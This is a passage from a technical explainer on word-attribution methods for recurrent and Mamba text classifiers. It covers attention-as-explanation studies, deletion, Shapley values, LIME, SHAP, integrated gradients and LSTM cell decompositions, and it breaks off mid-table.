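Mamba's recurrence has matrices that one can multiply out directly. Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model*, use them to score how strongly each token can affect a layer's outputs. In the notation used here, where the layer's output at step j is C_j h_j, a slight change in the input at position k changes that output through the product C_j A_j ... A_(k+1) B_k. The score adds up the sizes of these products:

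```
influence(k) = ‖C_k B_k‖ + Σ_(j>k) ‖C_j A_j A_(j-1) ... A_(k+1) B_k‖
```

The published formula has one fewer factor of A in each term of the sum, which matters little when the factors are near 1. Mabrok and Zafari compute the score for each layer and average it over layers. Although the score comes from the state equations, it is a kind of sensitivity rather than a measure of state movement, because it depends on the size of the token's input only through the matrices.

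They applied it to three Mamba language models, one with 130 million parameters and two with 2.8 billion. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on SlimPajama, a filtered text collection, content words scored 15 to 20% higher on average than function words such as "the" and "of". That agrees with the idea that a few informative words have most of the influence, though the difference is small compared with the gap between "superb" and "the" in a sentiment classifier.

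The finding is also uncertain. According to the paper's abstract, only this model of the three ranks content words higher, but according to its results section, all three do. Each category had about ten prompts, and some of the function-word prompts were strings like "The of and for the in the to the", so the comparison can't separate the effect of the kind of word from the effect of whether the text makes sense.

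The results on position also conflict. Prompts with the critical information at the end had the highest average scores, which Mabrok and Zafari interpret as a bias towards recent tokens. But tokens in the prompt scored higher than the tokens the model generated after them. The formula may be partly responsible for the second result, because it adds up later outputs and an early token has more of them.

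That sum over outputs comes from earlier work on image classifiers, which average the outputs of all positions before predicting a label. It would suit a text classifier that does the same, but a language model predicts the next token from the last output alone.

The calculation also treats A, B and C as fixed, although Mamba computes them from the tokens, so it misses any influence a word has by changing how the layer handles later words. In addition, the published algorithm uses B_k before the step size Δ_k scales it, which leaves out much of the gate's control over how strongly each token enters the state.

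None of the six experiments compares the score with a change in the model's output. In the one that altered the prompts, with typos and reordered words, Mabrok and Zafari measured only how the score changed. The score reasonably describes a layer's memory, but they have not shown that it identifies the words that determine a prediction.

### Attention weights

In a recurrent classifier with attention, a small additional network computes the weights for averaging the hidden states:

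```
s_t = qᵀ tanh(W_a h_t + b_a)
α_t = exp(s_t) / (exp(s_1) + ... + exp(s_T))
z   = w · Σ_t α_t h_t = Σ_t α_t (w · h_t)
```

Training sets the vectors q and b_a and the matrix W_a along with the model's other parameters. The weights α_t are positive and add up to 1, so they are easy to display as a heatmap over the words, and many papers have presented such heatmaps as explanations.

The last form of the equation shows two problems with reading attention weights as word influence. First, the contribution of position t is α_t times w · h_t, but the heatmap shows only α_t. If three positions have w · h_t equal to 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, the logit lies between 1.9 and 2.1 whatever the weights are, so the weights barely affect it even when the heatmap singles out one position. If the values are −1, 0 and 3, the weights decide the label. The second problem is that h_t is the state after token t, not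 the token itself. In a bidirectional network, that state can contain information from every word in the text.

### The case against attention as an explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. They reasoned that if so, the weights should agree with other measures of word importance, and very different weights should lead to different predictions. They trained bidirectional LSTMs with attention on seven two-class text datasets and on question-answering and sentence-pair tasks.

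For the first test they compared the ranking of words by attention with rankings by gradient and by the effect of deleting each word. They used Kendall's τ, which is the proportion of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the proportion they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means that 70% of pairs agree. For contrast they trained a network without recurrence, in which each h_t depends on word t alone. The ranges below cover the two classes of each dataset:

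| Dataset | Attention and gradients, LSTM | Attention and deletion, LSTM | Attention and gradients, no recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| AG News (two topics) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| 20 Newsgroups (two topics) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes (hospital records) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
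| Anemia (hospital records) | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |

Attention weights agreed modestly with gradient and deletion scores in models with recurrence, and much better in models without it. Gradients and deletion agreed with each other considerably better than either did with the LSTM's attention. Jain and Wallace suspected the same cause as in the second problem above: the network computes attention from states that mix many words, but the heatmap assigns each weight to a single word.

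For the second test, they kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the prediction, even when one word had held most of the weight. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the predicted probability within 0.01 of its original value. For many texts, the weights they found were almost completely different. In one negative film review, the original heatmap highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", but the predicted probability of a positive label was 0.01 with both.

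The main exception was the diabetes task. When the network predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words in the record are nearly conclusive evidence for the diagnosis. When the network predicted no diabetes, no such words were present, and alternative weights were easy to find. Attention weights therefore seem most trustworthy when all the evidence is in a few positions.

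### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the conclusion Jain and Wallace drew from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and chosen alternatives separately for each text, so no trained network had produced those alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that attention might provide "an explanation; not the explanation", in which case the existence of another explanation does not refute it.

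They first tested whether the networks needed attention by retraining them with equal weights on every state. The F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB, but only from 0.831 to 0.822 on SST and from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News. Where equal weights do nearly as well as learned ones, it is unsurprising that shuffled weights do too. They dropped both news tasks because equal weights did nearly as well on them.

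To see how much attention varies by chance, they trained the same network from eight random starting points. On SST, the weights were surprisingly similar across runs. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied so much that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights looked less remarkable.

Wiegreffe and Pinter next trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions while keeping their attention weights as different as possible. This was a fairer and harder test than changing the weights text by text, because one set of parameters had to produce the alternative weights for every text. On IMDB, such a network reached an F1 score of 0.906, as good as the original, with clearly different attention weights. They acknowledge that this supports the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but think the earlier experiments exaggerated how easy.

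Finally, they tested whether attention weights pick out informative words. They trained a simple classifier that processes each word separately, with no context, and combines the results using weights fixed in advance. The F1 scores were:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
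| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original LSTM's weights worked better than those the simple classifier learned, so they contain information about which words matter for the task. The alternative weights were usually much worse. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that ordinary attention learns something meaningful that the alternatives lack.

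On IMDB, however, the network that supplied the alternative weights still had an F1 score of 0.905 on its own, even though it put its weight on positions whose words were nearly useless to a classifier without context. This was possible only because the hidden states at those positions contained information from other words. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training tends to put weight on informative words, but that a network can be accurate without doing so.

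### Similar states

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, looked for the cause in the hidden states. If the states at all positions are similar, different weights give similar averages. They measured this similarity with conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all the states in the text. Conicity is 1 if all the states point the same way.

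Across their datasets, conicity in ordinary LSTMs ranged from 0.43 to 0.77. On IMDB it was 0.69, compared with 0.08 for vectors in random directions. The states are strongly similar but far from identical, since a cosine of 0.69 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. Conicity also ignores the readout, and two states at that angle could give quite different values of w · h_t. The direct evidence is that shuffling the attention weights had little effect on the output for several datasets.

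On Yelp, punctuation also received 28.6% of the attention, though it made up only 11.0% of the tokens. These weights may be sensible for the network, because the state at a full stop can summarise the sentence before it, but they make the heatmap look odd.

Mohankumar and colleagues tried two ways of making the states less alike. The Orthogonal LSTM subtracts from each new state its component along the mean of the earlier states. The Diversity LSTM keeps the usual equations but adds a penalty on conicity during training. The results for the Diversity LSTM on two datasets were:

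| | Yelp, ordinary | Yelp, Diversity | IMDB, ordinary | IMDB, Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.60% | 95.40% | 89.49% | 88.54% |
| Conicity | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Correlation of attention with gradients | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Attention on words sufficient for the label | 0.438 | 0.574 | 0.472 | 0.761 |

In the last row, a separate network chooses a small set of words from which the classifier can predict the label almost as well as from the full text. With the Diversity LSTM, attention on punctuation in Yelp reviews fell to 3.1%. Shuffling the weights changed the output substantially, and removing the states with the highest weights reversed the decision much sooner. Fifteen computer science graduates compared heatmaps and preferred the Diversity LSTM's for 72.3% of the Yelp examples.

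The drop in performance was modest on these two datasets but larger on some others. Accuracy on SST fell by 1.8 points, and the Orthogonal LSTM lost more than five points on diabetes. The change also helps only people who are willing to train a new classifier, because the Diversity LSTM's weights do not explain the decisions of an ordinary LSTM already in use.

The table's correlations for ordinary LSTMs are much higher than Jain and Wallace's. On IMDB, the table gives 0.80, while Jain and Wallace found a τ of 0.37. The networks were not identical, but the gap is probably due mainly to the measure. Mohankumar and colleagues used Pearson's correlation, which depends mostly on the few words with large scores. Jain and Wallace used Kendall's τ, which counts every pair of words equally, including the many pairs in a long review where neither word matters.

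Jain and Wallace had anticipated this objection. They answered that such noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and deletion, but it lowered that agreement less. Both points seem right. Attention in an ordinary LSTM often identifies the most important words in long film reviews, but it is less reliable elsewhere. On Amazon reviews, the Pearson correlation is only 0.43.

### After the dispute

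Later work has not settled whether attention weights can generally serve as explanations. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) found attention robust to adversarial changes of the weights and considered it a potential proxy for an explanation. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, judged that the debate was unlikely to end soon. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) concluded that the debate had neither proved nor disproved that attention is interpretable.

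Lopardo and colleagues analyzed a classifier with a single attention layer and no recurrence. They derived formulas for its gradients and LIME scores, and concluded that both capture more useful information than the attention weights alone. In one review, all the methods they compared ranked "questionable" as highly important, but only attention ranked "popular" highest. Only LIME and the gradient multiplied by the input showed that "questionable" counted against the positive label. Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot show that a word counts against a label.

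According to Lopardo and colleagues, *Order in the Court* (2021) compared explanation methods on a bidirectional LSTM and a small transformer and concluded that agreement between methods should not count as evidence unless the right answer is known. This weakens Jain and Wallace's first test, since gradients and deletion could agree and both be wrong. It does not affect the finding that very different weights can produce the same prediction.

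In a recurrent classifier, an attention weight is exactly the share of one hidden state in the average that the readout receives. Whether it also measures the influence of the word at that position depends on how much of the state comes from that word, which can't be determined from the weight alone. One can check by changing the text. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which predicts the laws relevant to a court case, treats attention over sentences as a partial explanation and tests it by removing the sentences with the highest weights and observing how the predictions change.

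## Deleting words and taking gradients

One can also score every word without attention weights, by measuring the effect of changing the input. Deleting a word is a large change, while a gradient measures the effect of a change too small to make by editing the text.

### Deleting one word at a time

Leave-one-out gives each token its removal effect:

```
removal(t) = z(text) − z(text without token t)
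```

A positive score means the token raised the logit. Scoring a text of T tokens takes T + 1 runs of the network and requires no access to its weights or states.

One can remove a token by deleting it and closing the gap, keeping its position but setting its vector to zero, or replacing it with another word. The choice of method can change even the sign of a score, as the review "superb cast yet dull" shows. With the writes and gates fixed as before, the network's output is −0.195. Without "superb" it would be −0.578, so the removal effect of "superb" is +0.383.

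| Word | Delete the word | Remove only its write | Output for the word alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | +0.383 | +0.383 | +0.716 |
| cast | −0.013 | +0.010 | +0.020 |
| yet | −0.022 | +0.029 | +0.050 |
| dull | −0.879 | −0.659 | −0.604 |

Deleting "cast" has a negative removal effect because it also removes the word's forget gate, which had erased more praise than the word added. Removing only what the word adds, while keeping its forget gate, gives a positive score. Setting a word's vector to zero in a real LSTM is between these two methods, because the LSTM still runs that step, with a forget gate that depends on the bias and the previous state.

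Substitution also gives different numbers. If a word with a write of −0.9 replaces "superb", the output falls by 0.613 instead of 0.383, because the new word favours the negative label. The score then measures the difference between the two words rather than the influence of "superb" alone, though that difference may be what one wants to know.

The removal effects in the table add up to −0.531, but the output is −0.195, so they are not shares of the output. They also assume fixed gates, whereas in a real LSTM deleting a word changes the later gates. If the forget gate at "dull" would have been 0.9 without "yet", as supposed earlier, the removal effect of "yet" would be −0.282 instead of −0.022. Running the network again on the shortened text includes such effects.

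The last column of the table shows the opposite approach, feeding the network each word as a complete text. Tamekuri, Nakamura and colleagues (2022), in *Providing Interpretability of Document Classification by Deep Neural Network with Self-attention*, did this with a bidirectional LSTM that sorts Japanese news articles into two topics. The output for a single word has a sign as well as a size but, as they point out, it cannot reflect context. In the table, "superb" alone has a stronger effect than "dull" alone, though deleting "dull" from the review changes the output more than twice as much as deleting "superb" does. They also tried taking only the sign from the single-word output and the size from attention or a gradient. This would suit topic classification, where most words that indicate a topic count for about the same in any context, but it would be a poor way to score "not", whose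 effect depends on the words around it.

### Erasure in three trained networks

In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Jiwei Li, Will Monroe and Dan Jurafsky used deletion to compare a plain network, an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM on SST. With five sentiment classes, the networks labelled 45.3%, 50.1% and 52.6% of sentences correctly. The score for a word was the relative increase in the loss when they erased it:

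```
importance = (L_without − L) / L,    L = −ln P(correct label)
```

They averaged this over all the test examples that contained the word. (The published formula has the opposite sign, but the published results follow this version.) Some of the scores were:

| Word | Bidirectional LSTM | LSTM | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|
| greatest | 9.46 | 5.59 | 0.74 |
| worst | 7.74 | 4.70 | 0.97 |
| hated | 6.56 | 3.51 | 4.34 |
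| love | 1.68 | 1.79 | 1.00 |
| disaster | 3.73 | 3.36 | 0.02 |

The bidirectional LSTM reacted most strongly to nine of the ten listed sentiment words, and the plain network reacted least to nine of the ten. "Masterpiece" had the highest score in both LSTMs, and it scored 104 in the bidirectional LSTM, 32 in the other LSTM and 3.3 in the plain network.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky attribute the difference to the gates. But the formula also gives higher scores to confident networks, because it divides by the original loss. If erasing a word lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.99 to 0.69, the importance is 36. An equal drop from 0.60 to 0.30 gives an importance of only 1.4. The bidirectional LSTM was the most accurate of the three networks and may well have been the most confident, so part of the difference could come from the division, which makes the size of the gaps less believable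 than the order of the networks.

The lowest possible score is −1, which means that erasing the word removed the whole loss. Many words scored close to −1 in the bidirectional LSTM. In "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", erasing "skip" removed 83% of the loss, because the network had treated the word as criticism. "Bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" had a similar effect. Such scores are useful for finding the causes of errors, but only because the formula uses the correct label. To explain the network's prediction, one has to use the probability of the predicted label instead. For a misclassified review, the two versions can give the same word scores with opposite signs.

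### Words that duplicate each other

Deleting one word at a time gives misleadingly low scores when several words supply the same evidence. Deleting one word of "excellent excellent" barely changes the output, but deleting both lowers it by 0.995. In a review with ten words of praise, removing any single word may have little effect, even though praise is the entire reason for the label. Tamekuri and colleagues raise the same problem and note that there are too many sets of words to test them all.

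Li, Monroe and Jurafsky looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label. They trained a second network by reinforcement learning to decide which words to delete. It received a reward of 1/n if deleting n words changed the label and nothing otherwise, with an adjustment that favoured keeping or deleting neighbouring words together. They applied this method to TripAdvisor hotel reviews with separate ratings for rooms, service, location and value.

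Li, Monroe and Jurafsky also trained a memory network, an attention-based model, and found that a bidirectional LSTM needed more deletions. The search sometimes deleted passages about the wrong aspect of the hotel, such as the service when the rating was for the rooms. They took these results as a sign that the memory network was the better model. The accuracies support this, since the LSTM chose the correct room rating, out of five, only 29.8% of the time. The search may therefore have deleted irrelevant passages because the LSTM did rely on them.

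### Shapley values

A small set that changes the label does not divide the credit among its members. The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, does so by averaging over every order in which one could add the words. Let z(S) be the output when the text contains only the words in the set S, in their original order. The Shapley value of word i is

```
φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (T − |S| − 1)! / T! ] · [ z(S with i) − z(S) ]
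```

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out word i, and |S| is the number of words in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the words of S come before i.

In "excellent excellent", a word adds 0.964 if it comes first and 0.031 if it comes second. These average to 0.497, the share "averaged over both orders" in the earlier comparison of four kinds of influence.

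The four-word review has 16 subsets. With its gates and writes fixed as before, the Shapley values are +0.543 for "superb", +0.001 for "cast", +0.009 for "yet" and −0.748 for "dull". They add up to −0.195. The value for "superb" is higher than its removal effect of +0.383 because the average includes texts without "dull", where nothing erases the praise.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, argue for Shapley values by showing that only they satisfy three desirable properties. The values add up to the difference between the output and a base value, a missing word gets zero, and a word's value does not fall if the model changes so that adding the word raises the output by at least as much as before in every context. The argument depends on accepting these properties, and the values depend on how z(S) is defined. Deleting the missing words gives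 a different z(S) than replacing them with neutral ones, and so different Shapley values.

### LIME and SHAP

Computing exact Shapley values requires the classifier's output for every subset of the text's tokens. This would take about 268 million runs for Su's 28-token water-heater review and about 5 × 10⁵² for a review of 175 words. Practical methods therefore test only a random sample of the subsets.

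Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a linear model to such a sample. It draws a random number of words to keep, chooses them at random, runs the classifier on what is left, and repeats this many times. Each shortened text gets the weight

```
exp(−D² / width²)
```

where D is its distance from the original. LIME then picks a limited number of words and fits a weighted linear model to the outputs, with one coefficient per word as its score. For text, its inputs record only whether a word is present, so it removes all copies of "excellent" at once. This avoids the problem of repeated words but gives every copy the same score, regardless of position.

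LIME can reveal that a classifier relies on irrelevant words even when its accuracy is high. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a support vector machine, a non-recurrent classifier, which separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. One of the words the classifier relied on was "Posting", from the message headers, which appeared in 22% of the training examples. Of those examples, 99% were in the atheism class.

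A linear model has no term for a pair of words, so it can only approximate the combined effect of "not" and "good". Ribeiro and colleagues accept that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is very nonlinear even near the original text, and they suggest measuring how well the linear model fits. They consider LIME fairly robust to sampling noise because it weights the samples, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrates several sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations. Repeating LIME with new random deletions is a simple way to check whether the top words come from the classifier or from the sample.

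Lundberg and Lee use the name SHAP for Shapley values in which z(S) is the model's expected output given the words in S. Their main sampling method, Kernel SHAP, also fits a linear model to shortened texts, but gives a text with s of the T words a different weight:

```
(T − 1) / [ C(T, s) · s · (T − s) ]
```

C(T, s) is the number of ways to choose s words out of T. For a four-word text, the weight is 0.25 with one or three words present and 0.125 with two. It is infinite for the full and the empty text, which forces the scores to add up exactly. With these weights and no penalty on the number of words, the fitted coefficients equal the Shapley values if the sample includes every subset. LIME's own weights usually give different coefficients.

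Estimating the expected output adds another assumption, because the missing words are normally filled in as if they were independent of the words that remain, which is seldom true of language. Sampling also takes many model runs. Leave-one-out needs 176 runs for a 175-word review, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues timed LIME with 5,000 samples, and averaging over just 100 random orders of the review's words takes 17,500 runs.

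### Gradients

Gradients are much cheaper, because one forward and one backward pass through the network give ∂z/∂x_t for every token. Most people turn this vector into a single number in one of two ways:

```
gradient norm:          ‖∂z/∂x_t‖
gradient times input:   x_t · ∂z/∂x_t
```

The gradient norm measures sensitivity and is never negative. Gradient times input can be positive or negative. It is a quick estimate of one kind of removal effect, how much the logit would fall if the token's vector were set to zero, assuming the logit changes linearly. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used it in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* to decide which words to delete from a text, and they report that this selected the same words as running the model on every possible deletion.

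The four-word review shows how the two scores differ. Here we take the gradient with respect to each word's write and hold the gates fixed.

| Word | Gradient | Gradient times write | Effect of removing the write |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.494 | +0.444 | +0.383 |
| cast | 0.519 | +0.010 | +0.010 |
| yet | 0.577 | +0.029 | +0.029 |
| dull | 0.962 | −0.673 | −0.659 |

"Cast" ranks above "superb" when words are ranked by gradient alone. "Cast" appears later, so fewer forget gates reduce its write, and a small addition to that write would change the output slightly more than the same addition to the write for "superb". But the write for "cast" is only 0.02. The gradient measures the effect per unit of write, so multiplying it by the write accounts for the size of the write.

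The products add up to −0.190, close to the output of −0.195, so each is nearly a word's share of the output. This works because tanh is almost linear between 0 and −0.195. The product for "superb" is a less accurate estimate of the effect of deleting the word, because deleting it takes the output to −0.578, where the curve is noticeably flatter.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

Gradient times input can fail completely where the function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives x no credit for the output, even though x is the only input.

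"Excellent excellent" has the same problem. Gradient times input assigns 0.0015 to the first word and 0.021 to the second, together about 2% of the output.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

```
IG_t = (x_t − x'_t) · ∫ ∂z(x' + α(x − x'))/∂x_t dα,    α from 0 to 1
```

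The scores always add up to z(x) − z(x′). In the example f(x), with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the integral is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. For "excellent excellent", the scores are 0.449 and 0.546, which add up to the full difference of 0.995. For the four-word review, the scores computed with respect to the writes, using a baseline of zero, are +0.456, +0.011, +0.030 and −0.691. These are close to the gradient-times-write scores.

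In practice, one replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, but they needed 100 to 1,000 for an LSTM translation system because that system is highly nonlinear. They advise checking the total and using more points if it is too far off.

This check matters for recurrent networks that settle into attractors. In the earlier one-unit network with two resting points, a positive first word followed by twenty neutral ones left the state at 0.957, and the exact integrated gradient of the first word is also 0.957. But nearly all of the change happens very close to the baseline, because even a tiny first input grows until the state reaches the attractor. Approximating the integral with 300 evenly spaced points misses this change and gives the word a score of practically zero.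 The error is visible because the scores add up to 0.957 less than they should, but someone who looked only at the ranking would conclude that the first word had no influence. Deleting the word gives the correct 0.957 with one extra run.

### Choosing a baseline

A baseline should represent a text without evidence. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a vector of zeros for every token, because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors and a zero vector is the shortest possible. They acknowledge that a sequence of zeros is not a valid text. In the translation system, they set all the vectors to zero except those of the markers for the start and end of the sentence.

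The baseline should also have an output near zero, since the scores account only for the difference from it. If the baseline has a logit of 0.5 and the review has a logit of 2, the scores account for 1.5. A word whose vector equals the baseline vector always scores zero because of the factor x_t − x′_t, even if replacing it with another word would change the label. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) describes the choice of baseline as an open research question. A sensible precaution is to repeat the calculation with the average word vector as the baseline and see whether the ranking changes.

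Sundararajan and colleagues also argued for their method from axioms, including that two inputs with the same role and value should get equal scores. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the claims of uniqueness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) repairs the argument with four sets of axioms, each of which singles out integrated gradients within a class of methods.

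Axioms can justify Shapley values just as well as integrated gradients, and the two methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of an output equal to the smaller of two inputs, with x_1 = 1, x_2 = 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients give all the credit to x_1, because x_1 is the smaller input along the entire line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each input 0.5, because the output stays at zero until both are present. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective", which seems right, because it depends on whether credit should go only to the input that limits the output or to both inputs that the output requires.

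### Gradients that fade for early words

In long texts, the vanishing gradients described earlier can give an early word a tiny score even if the network has used it. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues measured this in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019), using artificial sequences of 100 steps and 100 features. Each sequence was random noise, but they added 1 to a block of entries for one class and subtracted 1 from the block for the other. Accurate scores should be large in the block and small elsewhere.

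They compared the absolute gradients with the input using weighted Jaccard similarity, which divides the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. The published formula uses the whole input, including the noise, so even a perfect map would score well below 1.

| Position of the block | LSTM accuracy | LSTM similarity | Accuracy with input-cell attention | Similarity with input-cell attention |
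|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 0 to 30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.103 |
| Steps 30 to 70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.124 |
| Steps 70 to 100 | 100% | 0.019 | 100% | 0.110 |

The first row tells us little about gradients, because an LSTM with 53.4% accuracy had barely learned to use the block. The second row is much stronger evidence. Its LSTM classified nearly every sequence correctly, so it must have used the block in the middle, but its gradients there were too small to show it.

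Their explanation is that the forget gates shrink the gradient at every step. The derivation exaggerates the shrinkage because at every step it also multiplies by the output gate and the slope of the tanh, neither of which is in the direct path through the cell state. The experiment covers only these trained networks, so it doesn't show that every LSTM must behave this way.

Ismail and colleagues found a similar result with brain scans. They trained an LSTM to identify the task a person was doing, using recordings in which a rest period followed the task. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, but more than 70% of the features with the largest gradients came from that period. Removing the top 10% of features by the LSTM's own gradients lowered its accuracy by only 2%. Removing those with the largest gradients in another network lowered it by 6%, so some features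 the LSTM relied on ranked too low by its own gradients.

The other network used input-cell attention, the paper's proposed remedy. At each step, it feeds the LSTM a weighted combination of all the inputs so far, instead of the current input alone. This connects the last step directly to the first input, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through every state in between. Removing this network's own top features lowered its accuracy by 9.5%.

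The remedy requires training a different network, so it can't explain the decisions of an existing LSTM. It also reached only 77.6% accuracy when the position of the block varied between sequences, compared with 100% for an LSTM with ordinary attention over its hidden states. Deleting words is simpler for an existing classifier, because it doesn't depend on the slope at the final state.

### Texts unlike the training data

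Deletion also has a weakness, because the shortened texts may be unlike anything in the training data. Feng and colleagues showed that networks can behave strangely on such texts. Their method, input reduction, repeatedly removes the least important word and recomputes the scores for as long as the prediction stays the same. They also tried removing other words with low scores to find even shorter texts.

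"Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult" repeatedly deleted the least important word from an input for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. It tested this on three LSTM-based models, which answered questions about a passage, judged whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI), and answered questions about a picture. On average, the questions about passages and pictures were each reduced to 2.3 words, and the second sentence in SNLI to 1.5. One passage question asked what the inventor Tesla spent an investor's money on. When it was reduced to the single word "did", the model gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People's score on the passage questions fell from 80.6 to 31.7 when they saw only the reduced versions.

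Leave-one-out scores were also unstable. In one question, removing a single word that had seemed unimportant changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important.

Part of this is unsurprising, because a classifier with three labels must choose one for any input, and the method searches for words that preserve the choice. Gardner and colleagues also found that single words in SNLI are associated with particular labels. When Feng and colleagues gave reduced SNLI sentences to a second model with a different design, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time, which suggests that the remaining words often carried cues from the dataset that both models had learned. They mention similar results for sentiment analysis, where one surviving word such as "superb" would be a reasonable basis for the label. The high confidence is harder to justify, especially for a question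 reduced to "did".

They traced it to training, which rewards confident predictions on normal texts but never teaches the network to make uncertain predictions on fragments. They trained the models further, adding a reward for spreading probability evenly over the answers when the input was a reduced text. Accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed, but reduced questions about passages now averaged 5.0 words instead of 2.3, and people's score on them rose to 51.6. The same training with randomly shortened texts did not help.

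Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object to unfamiliar texts for a different reason. They accept that a deletion causes the change in a given model's output. But if training never included similar texts, the size of the change may depend on the random starting weights or the training settings rather than on anything the model learned from data. Their example is a sentiment classifier trained on single words. To score a word, one replaces it with a special mask token and compares the two outputs. The classifier never saw the mask during training, so its output for the mask is essentially arbitrary.

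To fix this, they add shortened copies of the training texts, with 50 to 95% of the tokens removed at random and the original label kept. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets and made the models much more robust to missing words. Some ways of removing words produced less unfamiliar inputs than others, but the extra training helped far more than the choice of removal method. The models were transformers, so it is unknown how much a recurrent classifier would benefit.

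The two kinds of extra training have nearly opposite goals. Hase and colleagues train a model to give the original label when most of the words are missing, while Feng and colleagues train it to be unsure when the remaining words are not enough. For sentiment, keeping the label makes sense if "superb" remains after the random removal, but not if only "the" and "of" do. Both methods change the classifier, so neither can correct the scores of one already in use.

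Single deletions may disrupt ordinary recurrent classifiers less than these results suggest. When Tamekuri and colleagues deleted words from news articles one at a time, the LSTM's output changed gradually, and deleting random words rarely reduced it much. A network that mostly adds up evidence should behave this way. Integrated gradients also use unfamiliar inputs, because every point between the baseline and the text consists of scaled-down word vectors that match no actual words.

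## Dividing the prediction into a share for each word

Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide the logit among the words, but they require running the network on inputs other than the original text. In a recurrent network, one can instead use the update equations, with the states and gates from the original run, to write the logit as a sum with one term per word.

### Two scores from the cell state

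With two classes, the logit of an LSTM is

```
z = w · ( o_T ⊙ tanh(c_T) )
```

The readout w and the last output gate o_T are the same for every word, so the problem is to split tanh(c_T). The simplest way is to add up the changes in tanh(c_t) from one token to the next. This gives the cell-difference score, one of two that Murdoch and Szlam proposed:

```
difference(t) = w · ( o_T ⊙ [ tanh(c_t) − tanh(c_(t-1)) ] )
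```

The scores add up to z because c_0 is zero and the intermediate values cancel. They are nearly the same as the movement of the hidden state along the readout, except that they use the last output gate for every word.

The cell difference measures a word's effect at the moment the network reads it, so a word keeps its full score even if later forget gates erase what it wrote. To correct this, Murdoch and Szlam went back to the unrolled cell state, in which each write appears multiplied by all the later forget gates. Call this surviving part e_t, so that c_T = e_1 + ... + e_T. Adding the surviving parts one at a time in reading order gives the cell decomposition:

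```
decomposition(t) = w · ( o_T ⊙ [ tanh(e_1 + ... + e_t) − tanh(e_1 + ... + e_(t-1)) ] )
```

(Murdoch and Szlam write both scores as factors that multiply to exp(z). The versions here are the logarithms of those factors.)

For "superb cast yet dull", with the same gates and writes as before, the scores are:

| Word | Surviving part | Cell difference | Cell decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | +0.462 | +0.716 | +0.431 |
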